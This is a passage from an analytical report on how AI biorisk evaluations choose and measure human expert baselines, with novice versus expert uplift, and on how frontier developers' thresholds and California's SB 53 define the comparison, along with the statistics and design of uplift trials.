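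OpenAI's wording may soon change. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). But it was still using the old levels in November, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the 17th, has separate sets of evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities.

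### How Anthropic's higher threshold changed

Anthropic has changed the person in its higher threshold more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) instead covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The weapon would have to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19 caused.

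Anthropic revised this threshold again in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. The policy's changelog lists no later change to it, so the wording in version 3.4 should be the May wording. It differs from the February version in three ways:

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Example of the user | Moderately resourced team with expert backing | Team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
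| What the model does | Significantly helps | Substitutes for scarce expertise that is the main barrier |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The change from helping to substituting matters most for measurement. Suppose a team without a specialist completes 5% of a set of safe projects, the same team with the model completes 20%, and a team with the specialist completes 60%. The model has quadrupled the team's success rate, which most people would call significant help. But it has closed only 27% of the gap to the team with the specialist, so it would be hard to call the model a substitute. Under the February wording, an evaluator could have made the case by comparing the team with and without the model, but under the May wording the evaluator also needs a comparison with the specialist.

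The new threshold is harder to reach in that respect, but the lower bar for harm makes it easier to reach. Whether Anthropic loosened or tightened the threshold overall depends on which of the two requirements a given model would have failed. In the changelog, Anthropic gives one reason for the revision, "to better track the threat model of concern", and does not explain what was wrong with the earlier wording. One plausible problem is that a team with expert backing can get significant help from any model that searches the literature well, even if the model has little effect on who could develop a new weapon. If so, asking about the scarce specialist is an improvement, because it focuses on what holds the team back.

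Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April, before it revised the threshold, and its assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September, after the revision. A difference between the two conclusions could therefore come from the models, the threshold or both, much as the result in *Daiichi Sankyo* changed when the court redefined the skilled person.

### "Expert-level assistance" in California law

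California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, uses a similar phrase in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a model will provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The risk must be that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The Act defines terms such as "frontier model", but it doesn't define "expert-level assistance" or describe the expert.

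The phrase leaves open which expert sets the level. Advice that an ordinary practitioner would give is much easier to match than advice from one of Anthropic's few hundred specialists. The phrase also describes the quality of the help but not who receives it. A model could give a beginner advice as good as a professor's that the beginner still might not be able to follow. The chemistry results in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* showed a similar split. Lawyers could argue about whether such a model provides expert-level assistance. The definition does require a material contribution to the harm, which gives some weight to what users can do with the advice, but it doesn't specify how to measure that contribution.

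The Act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This is a little like a control condition, because it sets aside what people could have found anyway. But the exclusion depends on what is accessible, while an uplift study measures what participants actually find. A model that summarised an obscure article, such as Horst Ganz's on ear drops, could give uplift to someone who had missed it, even though the information might fall within the exclusion.

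It is also unclear how the exclusion applies when a model combines facts from many public sources. Each fact may be easy to find, even though no other source puts them together in the right order and fits them to the user's problem. The phrase "substantially similar form" suggests that the combination could still count towards the risk, but the Act contains no test for similarity. Much of what an expert does for a beginner is select and explain public knowledge, so a broad reading of the exclusion would leave little for "expert-level assistance" to cover.

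These gaps matter less than they would in a law that banned models above a fixed level of ability. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that explain how they define and assess their own thresholds, so each company chooses the people in its comparisons. In OpenAI's framework for complying with the Act, the middle CBRN tier concerns help to novices, and one example is information similar to "direct interactions with subject matter experts". That is a sensible reading because it specifies both the quality of the help and who gets it. Another company could comply with a framework based on a different kind of person, which would make the two companies' reports hard to compare.

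### Should evaluators worry more about novices or experts?

One reason to concentrate on novices is that there are many of them. Far more people have a science degree than could develop a new weapon, so a small change in each person's chances could add up. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would not protect its models from certain insiders because the threat it had in mind involved "large numbers of users" getting access to a model without safeguards. OpenAI likewise associates its High threshold with more likely and more frequent attacks by people outside governments. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI was concerned its models would soon be capable of "novice uplift" unless it took precautions.

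Novices also have the most to learn from a model, because an experienced scientist already knows much of what it can explain. A beginner may be stuck because they lack a single explanation. Google expects low to medium resourced actors to get the most CBRN uplift, although it has not said how much of that group is untrained.

The argument for testing experts is that they can do more with a model's help. They can recognise wrong answers, which the novices studied by Zhang and colleagues often seem to have been unable to do, and they already have practical skills that a model can't teach in a conversation. A beginner who fails at ten steps will still fail if the model fixes three of them, but an expert who fails at only one might succeed once the model fixes it. Experts could also cause greater harm. OpenAI warns that a novel biological threat at its Critical level could kill millions of people,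 and that society has few existing safeguards against it.

Both arguments can be right about the people they describe. They conflict because total harm depends on several numbers multiplied together:

added harm = number of attempts × increase in success rate × harm per success

Suppose a model raises the success rate of 1,000 novices from 0.1% to 0.3%, and that of ten expert teams from 10% to 20%. If each novice and each team makes one attempt, the model adds two novice successes and one expert success. It therefore adds twice as much harm through novices as through experts if every success is equally harmful, but more through experts if an expert team's success does more than twice the harm of a novice's. If it does fifty times the harm, the expert teams would account for about 96% of the added harm.

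An uplift study can estimate only the increase in success rates. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to cause mass harm, and the harm from each success depends on what they would make and how governments would respond. Advocates of either view therefore also need evidence about intentions and consequences, which is much harder to get. But if the true success rate for novices stays at zero even with the model, the number of novices makes no difference, and a trial can at least provide evidence that the rate is zero.

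Measuring expert uplift would probably be more useful for the leading developers' next decisions than measuring novice uplift. OpenAI already rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical risks, and Anthropic already applies the protections tied to its lower threshold, so another trial showing that novices benefit would not by itself change which safeguards either company needs. It is still unsettled for both companies whether a model has reached the higher threshold, where the users are experts or well-resourced teams. Evaluators have also tested expert uplift less.

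Novice trials would still help check whether existing safeguards are justified. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule that out, so a High rating does not prove that anyone has measured novice uplift. A developer that has less capable models or wants to relax its safeguards would also need to start with novices.

The debate over novices and experts can also leave out the people in between. Laboratory technicians, doctoral students and working scientists in neighbouring fields have practical skills that beginners lack, and they far outnumber leading specialists. Among the three policies' biological thresholds, only Anthropic's clearly refers to this group, by including recent PhDs as support for a well-resourced team. If a model helps the middle group most, trials that recruit only first-year students and professors would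 miss that effect.

### Matching the people to the claim

The table below lists suitable people for common claims about a model. "Same people" means participants with the same level of skill, whom evaluators would assign to groups at random where possible.

| Claim | Participants | Control condition | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps novices with a known kind of task | People with a basic technical background | Same people without the model | Ordinary practitioners in the field |
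| The model helps experts | Practitioners who do this kind of work | Same people with their usual tools but without the model | Leading specialists |
| The model can replace a rare specialist | A skilled team that lacks the specialist | Same team with neither model nor specialist | Same team with the specialist |
| The model is as useful as a research engineer | The company's researchers | Same researchers with neither the model nor an extra engineer | Same researchers with a human engineer |
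| The model gives expert-level advice | None, though experts grade the advice without knowing its source | None, unless the claim is also about uplift | Advice written by practising experts |
| The model alone matches experts | None | None | Experts doing the same task |

The human baselines are defaults that an evaluator can change to suit the question. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether experts using the model now outperform others in their profession should compare them with ordinary practitioners instead of leading specialists. The participants and the control condition are less flexible, because without them there is no evidence that the model caused the improvement.

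A common mismatch is to cite an above-expert test score as proof of novice uplift. Claude Mythos 5.1's lead over experts on the Virology Capabilities Test supports the claim in the last row of the table, at least for the kinds of question on the test. But it doesn't show how often novices succeed with or without the model. To support the claim about novices, the evaluator would have to give novices the same kind of problem and withhold the model from some of them. The test score could then help explain the result. For example, if the model did well alone but the novices using it did badly, the likely obstacle would be how they used it.

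The opposite error is to treat a failed novice trial as reassurance about experts. For example, a safe project might have a planning stage that any trained scientist can complete and a design stage that usually requires a specialist. If novices fail at the planning stage with or without the model, the trial will show no uplift. But a team of recent PhDs might complete the planning every time, and the model might raise its success rate at the design stage from 5% to 40%. The novice trial could not have detected that gain, because none of its participants reached the design stage. Evaluators who can't afford to recruit whole teams could give individual scientists a finished plan and test them only on the design stage. This would save months of work but miss any help the model gives a team in fitting the two stages together.

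## Finding experts and turning their scores into one standard

Once an evaluator has decided that a comparison needs practising virologists, for example, they have to find people who fit that description. They then have to turn those people's scores, which may be far apart, into a single standard that a model can meet or miss.

### How to tell who is an expert

A degree is a useful sign of knowledge within its own field. GPQA is a set of difficult four-option science questions, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has collected human scores on its "diamond" subset. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the subject scored 81.2%, while people at the same level in other subjects scored 21.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. These scores exaggerate the gap, since GPQA's creators chose the diamond questions partly because experts got them right and outsiders got them wrong.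 When OpenAI recruited its own PhD-level experts, they scored 69.7%. Still, a doctorate in chemistry is clearly a poor qualification for a virology baseline. Even a doctorate in virology doesn't guarantee laboratory skill, since some virologists work entirely on computers and have never maintained a cell culture.

Years of practice may be a poor criterion to add when selecting experts. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of doctors. In just over half of them, performance fell on every measure as years in practice rose. Older doctors may have learned methods that are now out of date. Long experience can also be narrow, as with a technician who has run the same test for twenty years.

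Another approach is to ask people in the field who its best practitioners are. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions, then compared the predictions with the results. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings poorly predicted actual performance. Peer nomination may still be the only way to find one of the few hundred specialists in Anthropic's higher threshold. However, it mostly measures reputation, and well-known scientists often run large laboratories and haven't done an experiment themselves for years.

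A screening test measures skill more directly than credentials do, and it identifies people whose credentials overstate their ability. But the pass mark also affects the baseline. If the screening test resembles the main test, a high pass mark produces a panel of strong performers, and it would be wrong to present their average as typical of the field. A written screening test also favours people who are good at written tests.

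The best evidence of expertise is that a person has recently done the task, or something close to it, and that someone else can inspect the result. This takes much longer to check than a degree, and a single success may have been due to luck or a colleague's help. Few people will have done the exact task the evaluator chose. A reasonable compromise is to admit people based on recent hands-on work and also report their degrees and experience.

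### Knowing about a task and doing it by hand

Recent hands-on work matters because people can know a lot about a manual task without being able to do it. *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, describes how British laboratories tried to copy a new kind of laser. Nobody succeeded using written instructions alone. The scientists who built a working laser had all been in contact with people who had already built one, and they couldn't tell whether they had learned the skill until they tried.

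Researchers call this kind of knowledge tacit, and written tests can measure some of it. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a 60-question multiple-choice test that includes questions meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't tried the procedure. For another test, TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out laboratory procedures they had used, add realistic mistakes, and describe how the experiment failed as a result. Someone who can explain these failures has probably learned things that aren't in textbooks.

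But the person still only has to give the right answer. Neither test measures whether they can carry out the procedure without contaminating it. This matters when comparing people with models, because experienced laboratory scientists usually have that manual skill anyway, whereas a model with the same score has shown only that it can give good advice to a user who would have to do the physical work.

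### Why experts in one field score so differently

Virologists often depend on each other for tacit knowledge. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a paper from the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio, includes a virologist's recollection of dealing with failed experiments during a PhD. The virologist would usually ask several colleagues, who had spent between two and twenty years working with variations of a specific technique. When expertise is divided this way, a person can be excellent at one method and hardly better than a student at another.

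Matching questions to experts' specialities can change a baseline substantially. Suppose virology had five equal specialities, and every virologist answered 50% of the questions in their own speciality correctly and 15% of the others. The virologists would average 22% if the evaluator assigned questions at random, and 50% if the evaluator matched questions to specialities. A model that scored 35% in every speciality would be "above expert" by the first baseline and "below expert" by the second.

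Matching experts to questions in their own areas is usually fairer, because anyone who needed help with a technique would look for a person who knew it. But the experts then answer different questions, so an evaluator can't simply rank their scores and has to compare the model with each expert on the questions that expert answered. Matching also relies on experts to know what they are good at.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

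Götting and colleagues (2025) matched questions in this way for the *Virology Capabilities Test*, on which Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged almost six years. It found many of them by talking to people at the American Society of Virology's annual meeting, and others by email.

Sixty-eight of these virologists wrote the test, contributing more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, with neither side knowing who the other was. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The questions cover practical methods that someone could misuse, along with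 closely related ones. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and some material it considered too hazardous.

For the human baseline, 36 virologists answered sets of questions tailored to the areas they said they knew best. They could use the internet, as eWeek reported, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on that person's own questions, and o3 outscored 94% of them.

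The marking is strict, so a score of 22.1% is less poor than it sounds for people working within their speciality. Each question has four to ten statements, and participants get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones. An expert who judged each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole question right only 21% of the time. When OpenAI tested o3 on SecureBio's virology questions in a format with one correct answer, it gave the average human score as 40%. Someone who saw the two baselines in separate documents, without the marking rules, could easily conclude that the experts who scored 22.1% were worse.

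The answer key also affects the result. It records what a few virologists agreed was the right solution, so a participant who disagrees with it may be wrong or may know another method that works. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying the consensus, while models were surprisingly good at it, perhaps because they learn from the writings of the whole field. This ability is useful to someone whose experiment has failed. But SecureBio also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and began to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

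Model scores have kept rising since then.

| Model | Score | Share of experts it beat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 58% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 61% | not reported |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median virologist. Google released it in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first to beat every virologist on the panel. GPT-5.5 also beat everyone on the panel when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and the last two scores are from its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December.

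Those last two scores leave out questions the model refused to answer. In its own test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI got 55.8% when it counted refusals as wrong and 63.1% when it counted them as right. Leaving them out would give about 60%, if every refusal scored zero. All three figures are far above the virologists' average, so the way refusals are counted makes little difference here.

The virology test has lasted unusually long. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models mostly scored below expert baselines on public multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023, but then rapidly approached perfect scores on most of them. Once every new model beats every expert on a test, it can show how much better one model is than another at expert work only if their scores still differ.

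### Ten experts, one model and several answers

Suppose ten experts score 12, 18, 20, 24, 26, 30, 34, 40, 52 and 64% on a test, and a model scores 45%. Whether the model is "above expert" depends on how the evaluator combines the ten scores.

| Standard | Value | Model at 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32% | Above |
| Median | 28% | Above |
| 80th percentile | 40% to 50%, depending on the formula | Above or below |
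| Best performer | 64% | Below |
| Group consensus | Needs the experts' individual answers | Unknown |

The mean is the most familiar of these, but a few very high scores can pull it up. If the best expert had scored 94% instead of 64%, the mean would have risen to 35% and the median would have stayed at 28%. The median therefore describes an ordinary practitioner better, at least if the panel consists of ordinary practitioners.

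A high percentile represents a strong practitioner, but it is hard to determine in a small panel. The 80th percentile of ten people falls between the eighth and the ninth, and common spreadsheet formulas place it differently. In this example, one formula gives 42.4% and another gives 49.6%. The model scores above the first figure and below the second, so the verdict could depend on which formula the analyst used.

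The best performer is the natural standard for asking whether any human can do what the model does. Its weakness is that it depends heavily on how many people take part. If the evaluator had recruited only some of these ten experts, chosen at random, the standard would have been lower:

| Experts recruited | Average score of the best one | Chance that a model at 45% beats them all |
|---|---|---|
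| 1 | 32% | 80% |
| 2 | 41% | 62% |
| 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 5 | 55% | 22% |
| 10 | 64% | 0% |

A developer could thus make a model look more or less impressive by changing the size of the panel, without changing the kind of expert. GPT-5.5 beat all 36 virologists on SecureBio's panel, but at the usual 95% confidence level, up to 8% of similar virologists could still do better. The result is strong evidence that the model outscores ordinary virologists on this test, but much weaker evidence that it outscores the field's leading specialists, few of whom may have been on the panel.

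Unlike the other standards, group consensus can't be calculated from people's total scores. OpenAI takes the experts' most common answer to each question and marks that. If five experts each have a 60% chance of being right on a question with two options, and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 68% of the time. The benefit disappears when the experts share the same misconception.

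A vote also leaves out discussion, in which the one person who knows the technique could persuade the others, or a confident senior colleague could mislead them. In March 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for a study of how a group of experts performs on the virology test. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* explains that comparing AI with experts working together helps put its abilities in context. This comparison makes sense, since the well-resourced team in Anthropic's threshold would not be one virologist working alone. On the virology test, though, a group's score would partly measure how well one group of virologists agrees with another, because the answer key also came from a small group's consensus.

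### The standards in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI has used several of these standards, sometimes for the same test. Its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini gives two for the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. The 80th-percentile expert scored 63%, and the experts' consensus scored 80%. All but one of the models shown beat the first figure, while none of the o3 and o4-mini models beat the second. Whether the models seem to have overtaken strong experts therefore depends on which standard a reader sees.

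The same document compares models with 19 PhD scientists on ProtocolQA, which asks how to fix errors in published laboratory procedures. It gives the median expert score as 42% and the consensus as 54%. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also called 54% the consensus, but in August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) described it as the 80th-percentile expert's score. One of these labels is probably wrong, though the two scores could happen to be equal. The March system card also calls the virologists' 22.1% a median, whereas SecureBio reports it as an average.

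Those labels may be slips, but the change in the virology standard was substantive. In March, OpenAI compared models with an expert baseline of 22.1%. By August it was using 31%, an estimate of the 80th percentile based on the 78th-percentile virologist's score of 30.8%. Every recent model scores above both figures, but a model that scored 27% would have been above the March baseline and below the August one.

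The September system card for GPT-6 Astra mixes two standards across four tests:

| Test | Standard | Astra, refusals wrong | Astra, refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% (80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% (consensus) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

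OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the standard on three of the four tests, and treated the model as High for biological and chemical risks as a precaution. Astra was above the standard on one of the three, the tacit-knowledge test, only if its refusals count as right answers. It refused 16 of that test's 60 questions, so its score could be anywhere between 63.3% and 90%, depending on how many of those it could have answered. Using the upper figure is sensible for safety, since a refusal may hide an ability that a determined user could get at, but that figure is a maximum rather than an estimate of what the model knows.

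On ProtocolQA, the choice of expert standard can change whether Astra falls short. Astra scores well below the 54% standard however OpenAI treats refusals. It would score just below the median expert's 42% if refusals counted as wrong answers, and just above if they counted as right.

The median seems the better standard for OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns help for novices. A novice who could call on a typical PhD scientist at any hour would already have a lot of help, so requiring a model to beat four experts out of five sets the bar higher than the threat requires. A high percentile makes more sense for the Critical threshold, where the user is an expert and would gain little from an average colleague's advice. OpenAI calls these standards "indicative" and also uses other evidence, such as outside testing and laboratory studies.

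### Small panels, luck and effort

Any of these figures would change if the evaluator repeated the exercise with different experts. For the ten invented scores, the standard deviation is 16.1 points, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval for the mean:

32 ± 2.26 × 16.1 ÷ √10 = 32 ± 11.5

The true average for this kind of expert could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 44%. A model that scored 45% would be just above this range. A model that scored 40% would have beaten the panel's average by eight points, but the evaluator couldn't be confident that it was better than the average expert. Adding experts narrows the range slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of their number. Forty experts with a similar spread of scores would narrow it to about five points either side of their average.

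Real panels are often small. Only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench, so its 80th-percentile standard depends on the scores of one or two people near the top. Percentages can also make results from a small panel look more precise than they are. o3 beat 34 of 36 virologists, or 94%, but if those 36 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 81% to 99%.

In practice, the sample is never quite random. People who stop to talk at a conference, have spare evenings and like puzzles may score differently from their colleagues, and no formula based on the panel's own results can correct for that.

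Luck also affects each person's score. If the ten invented experts answered only 20 questions each, chance would create a spread of about 10 points between people of equal ability. The expert who scored 64% would probably have been a bit lucky as well as very good, and a simple statistical correction would put their true level nearer 50%. The problem is worst when evaluators match questions closely to specialities, because each expert then answers fewer questions. On SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

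Effort is harder to measure than luck. A tired or bored expert scores below their real ability, which lowers the baseline and makes the model, which doesn't get bored, look better. Paying a flat fee for each completed question rewards people for hurrying. Paying by the hour removes that pressure but gives no reason to think hard, so a bonus for correct answers is probably worth the extra cost. Evaluators could also include a few questions that anyone in the field should get right, to spot participants who have stopped trying.

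The amount of pay also affects who takes part. A fee that attracts a doctoral student may not interest a professor, so a panel recruited with modest payments will tend to be junior, even if the invitation asks for "experts". This matters a lot if the baseline is meant to represent leading specialists, but little if it is meant to represent ordinary practitioners. Recruiting leading specialists might require paying consulting rates or persuading them that the research is important.

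### Placing people and models on one scale

Evaluators could get more out of small panels if they could combine results from many tests. Researchers from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind have a method of doing this for models, known as the Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks. It gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and assumes that scores depend on the distance between them:

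expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each test's slope measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because all models and tests share the same scale, researchers can compare two models that never took the same test.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to the scale by treating groups of them as if they were models.

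| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

On a test with a difficulty of 2.54 and a slope of 1, for example, a skilled generalist should score 27% and a domain expert 50%. GPT-5 was the strongest model in the database. The lab concluded that models had passed domain experts in 2025 and were approaching committees, and it projected that they would reach the level of top performers around October 2027.

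The order of the human groups looks right, but the evidence for it is weak. Most groups have only two to four scores. The domain expert's position is based on the two GPQA panels, which differ by more than 11 points, and on a figure for another test that its authors estimated without testing anyone. One of the two top performers is the best player of a game about recognising places, and the other is a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the two figures for committees is the rate at which finance experts agreed with each other, not a test score. None of these people took a laboratory biology test, so we can infer almost nothing about virologists from the "domain expert" level on this scale.

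The assumption that a single scale fits everyone causes a deeper problem. When the lab used all 38 tests in the database, the average human ranked above the domain expert. Average people had mostly taken tests of common sense, which are easy for humans but have been hard for AI, while experts had mostly taken hard science tests. The lab therefore removed eight tests and kept mainly technical and scientific ones. It had a good reason to do this, but the sensible order of the groups is less impressive because the tests that disrupted it were removed. The projection for top performers also has a 95% range of only ten months, from May 2027 to March 2028, which seems far too narrow when two people define the target.

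Wei and colleagues, whom the lab cites, found that human baselines in AI evaluations are generally too poorly designed and documented to support firm comparisons, and proposed a checklist for reporting them. A formula that combines such baselines can't correct problems in their design or documentation.

A scale limited to one field would be more trustworthy. SecureBio's dashboard of biology results includes a Bio Capabilities Index for models, calculated with the same method as Epoch AI's general index. To place virologists on a scale like that, the same people would have to take several tests of different difficulty, which hardly any panel has done. Thirty virologists who each took an easy, a medium and a hard test would show where experts fall on the scale much better than three separate panels of thirty that each took one of these tests.

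## Setting the tools, time and help people may use

A panel's scores also depend on its working conditions, which published results often leave out. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that it is often hard to tell from a model's documentation whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise.

### What to allow

Limiting participants' tools, time or help usually makes a result easier to interpret, because fewer things could explain it, but it also makes the task less like real work.

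A test that bars reference works and search measures what people remember. Few professionals work from memory, so their scores would understate what they can do. An evaluator could instead give everyone the same fixed library of documents, which would let another team repeat the study years later. But participants would no longer have to search the whole web for the right document, and finding it may be much of the help a model gives a beginner.

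If both groups have the same specialist software, any difference between them comes from the model, including its help with using that software. Withholding the software from both groups isolates what the model adds to a person's own reasoning, but makes professionals look weaker than they are at work. A ban on "AI" can also exclude specialist software by accident, such as AlphaFold, an AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins that biologists were using before ChatGPT existed. A ban on general-purpose chatbots would be clearer.

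Barring people from consulting colleagues isolates individual ability. This is unrealistic for most science; the virologist, for example, took failed experiments to several colleagues. It may be quite realistic for someone planning an attack alone, who could hardly ask a virologist for advice without arousing suspicion. Members of a well-resourced team can consult each other, so an evaluator studying such a team should let participants do the same.

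A study that bars participants from all other AI systems measures the full effect of having a model. If participants can keep the systems they already use, the study measures what the new model adds. Keeping them is closer to how many people now work, but the comparison then changes whenever those systems improve.

Without a laboratory, participants can only write plans, so the study tests their knowledge but not their manual skill. A study in a fully stocked laboratory also tests manual skill, but it spares participants the work of obtaining and setting up equipment. That work may be the hardest part for a real beginner. If so, the success rate applies only to people who already have a laboratory.

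A short time limit favours people who already know the answer, whereas someone planning an attack may have months. Suppose that 10% of novices working without a model and 30% of those working with one succeed within an hour, and that after a week 28% and 32% have succeeded. In that case, the model saves a lot of time but makes little difference to how many novices eventually succeed. Evaluators can tell these effects apart by recording when each participant succeeds.

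A fixed project budget tests people's judgement because they have to decide which experiments are worth paying for. A generous budget can hide poor judgement by letting them try everything. Real attackers' budgets range from a hobbyist's savings to state funding, so no single figure is realistic for all of them. The evaluator should also report what the model was allowed to spend, because a model that reasons for longer costs more and often does better.

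Finally, people new to the software or laboratory will spend part of the session finding their way around. A practice session reduces this, although a real beginner might not get one, and too much practice on similar tasks would mean the participants were no longer novices. A simple compromise is to let them practise with the tools on an unrelated task.

### What "internet only" means now

Many uplift studies give the control group only the internet, which used to be a fairly clear condition. But in May 2024, Google began putting AI-written summaries above ordinary search results for users in the United States, and other search engines have similar features. A participant who searches may therefore read a language model's answer before opening any web page, without breaking a rule against chatbots.

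The invented example, in which novices succeeded 30% of the time with the model, shows how much this could matter. In the table's hypothetical figures, AI summaries raise the control group's success rate from 10% to 16%, and a free chatbot raises it to 28%.

| What the control group may use | Control group's success rate | Model's measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Web search with no AI answers | 10% | 20 points |
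| Web search with AI summaries | 16% | 14 points |
| Web search and any free chatbot | 28% | 2 points |

A study could describe any of these control groups as having "the internet". Hiding AI answers is right for measuring what generative AI adds as a whole, while leaving the summaries in better shows what the model adds for someone who already uses ordinary web search.

Removing AI answers from web search takes some effort. In 2024 Google introduced a "Web" filter that shows only links, and an administrator can block chatbot sites. But participants can still land on pages that a language model wrote, and no filter reliably catches those. AI summaries also don't appear for every search, so two people in the same control group may get different amounts of AI help. Evaluators could save each participant's search results to measure how often AI answers appeared. They should also describe the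 condition in full, for example as "web search with AI summaries hidden".

### Control groups that use AI anyway

Some people will use a chatbot even when the rules forbid it, since anyone with a phone can get one. Paskov and colleagues call this contamination. They distinguish it from spillover, in which AI's influence spreads indirectly, for instance when an assisted participant tells a friend in the control group about a useful strategy. One of their interviewees expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in a drug trial, where people who aren't given the drug probably can't get it.

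Contamination makes a model look less helpful. If the people who cheat gain as much from the model as everyone else would, then:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − share of the control group that used the model)

If a quarter of the hypothetical control group secretly used the model, its success rate would rise from 10% to 15%, and the measured uplift would fall from 20 percentage points to 15.

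The interviewees proposed several remedies. Evaluators can monitor the control group's use of AI and remove people who break the rules. They can hand out restricted Chromebooks or block sites on the network, which should work well in a supervised room but won't stop someone at home from picking up a phone. Scheduling the groups at different times, or recruiting from scattered places, limits spillover. After the study, evaluators can let participants admit to using AI without penalty. Several interviewees also wanted incentives to comply, so that a study doesn't rely only on catching people who break the rules.

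Removing rule-breakers can distort the measured uplift, because it can undo the comparability that random assignment gave the groups. Suppose 30% of the treatment group succeed. In a control group of 100 people, ten would have succeeded honestly, but 25 cheat and are removed. If the cheaters were all struggling and none would have succeeded honestly, the remaining 75 people include all ten successes, so their success rate is 13% and the measured uplift is 17 points. If the cheaters were instead the most resourceful people and would have supplied eight of the ten successes, the remaining success rate is under 3% and the measured uplift is 27 points.

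An amnesty helps if evaluators keep everyone in the analysis and use the admissions to adjust the result. In the earlier example, three-quarters of the control group followed the rules, so dividing the measured 15 points by 0.75 gives the true 20. The adjustment is only as accurate as the admissions, and people may not believe there is no penalty unless they have already been paid.

A bonus for correct answers encourages effort, but it can also give the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. Evaluators who offer one probably need to supervise the work or pay extra for a screen recording that shows no AI use.

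Longer, more realistic studies are harder to supervise than ones that last an afternoon, because participants have more chances to cheat or compare notes. The developer also has more time to change the model. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests, and could no longer get the earlier version. Guaranteed access to a fixed version would solve this problem, but if the model runs on a company's servers, only that company can provide it.

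### Skill at using AI

Two people with the same model may get very different amounts of help from it, depending on how they phrase their requests, whether they notice wrong answers, and how they combine the model with other tools. Skill at using a model is separate from expertise in the subject. A first-year student may have more practice with chatbots than a professor of virology.

An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it. An average can hide the effect of this difference in skill. Suppose half of the assisted novices in the invented example are good at using AI and succeed 45% of the time, while the other half succeed 15% of the time. The average is still 30%. If all of them would have succeeded 10% of the time alone, the model adds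 35 percentage points for the skilled users and five for the rest. A developer who saw only the average gain of 20 points would underestimate the skilled users' gain by 15 points.

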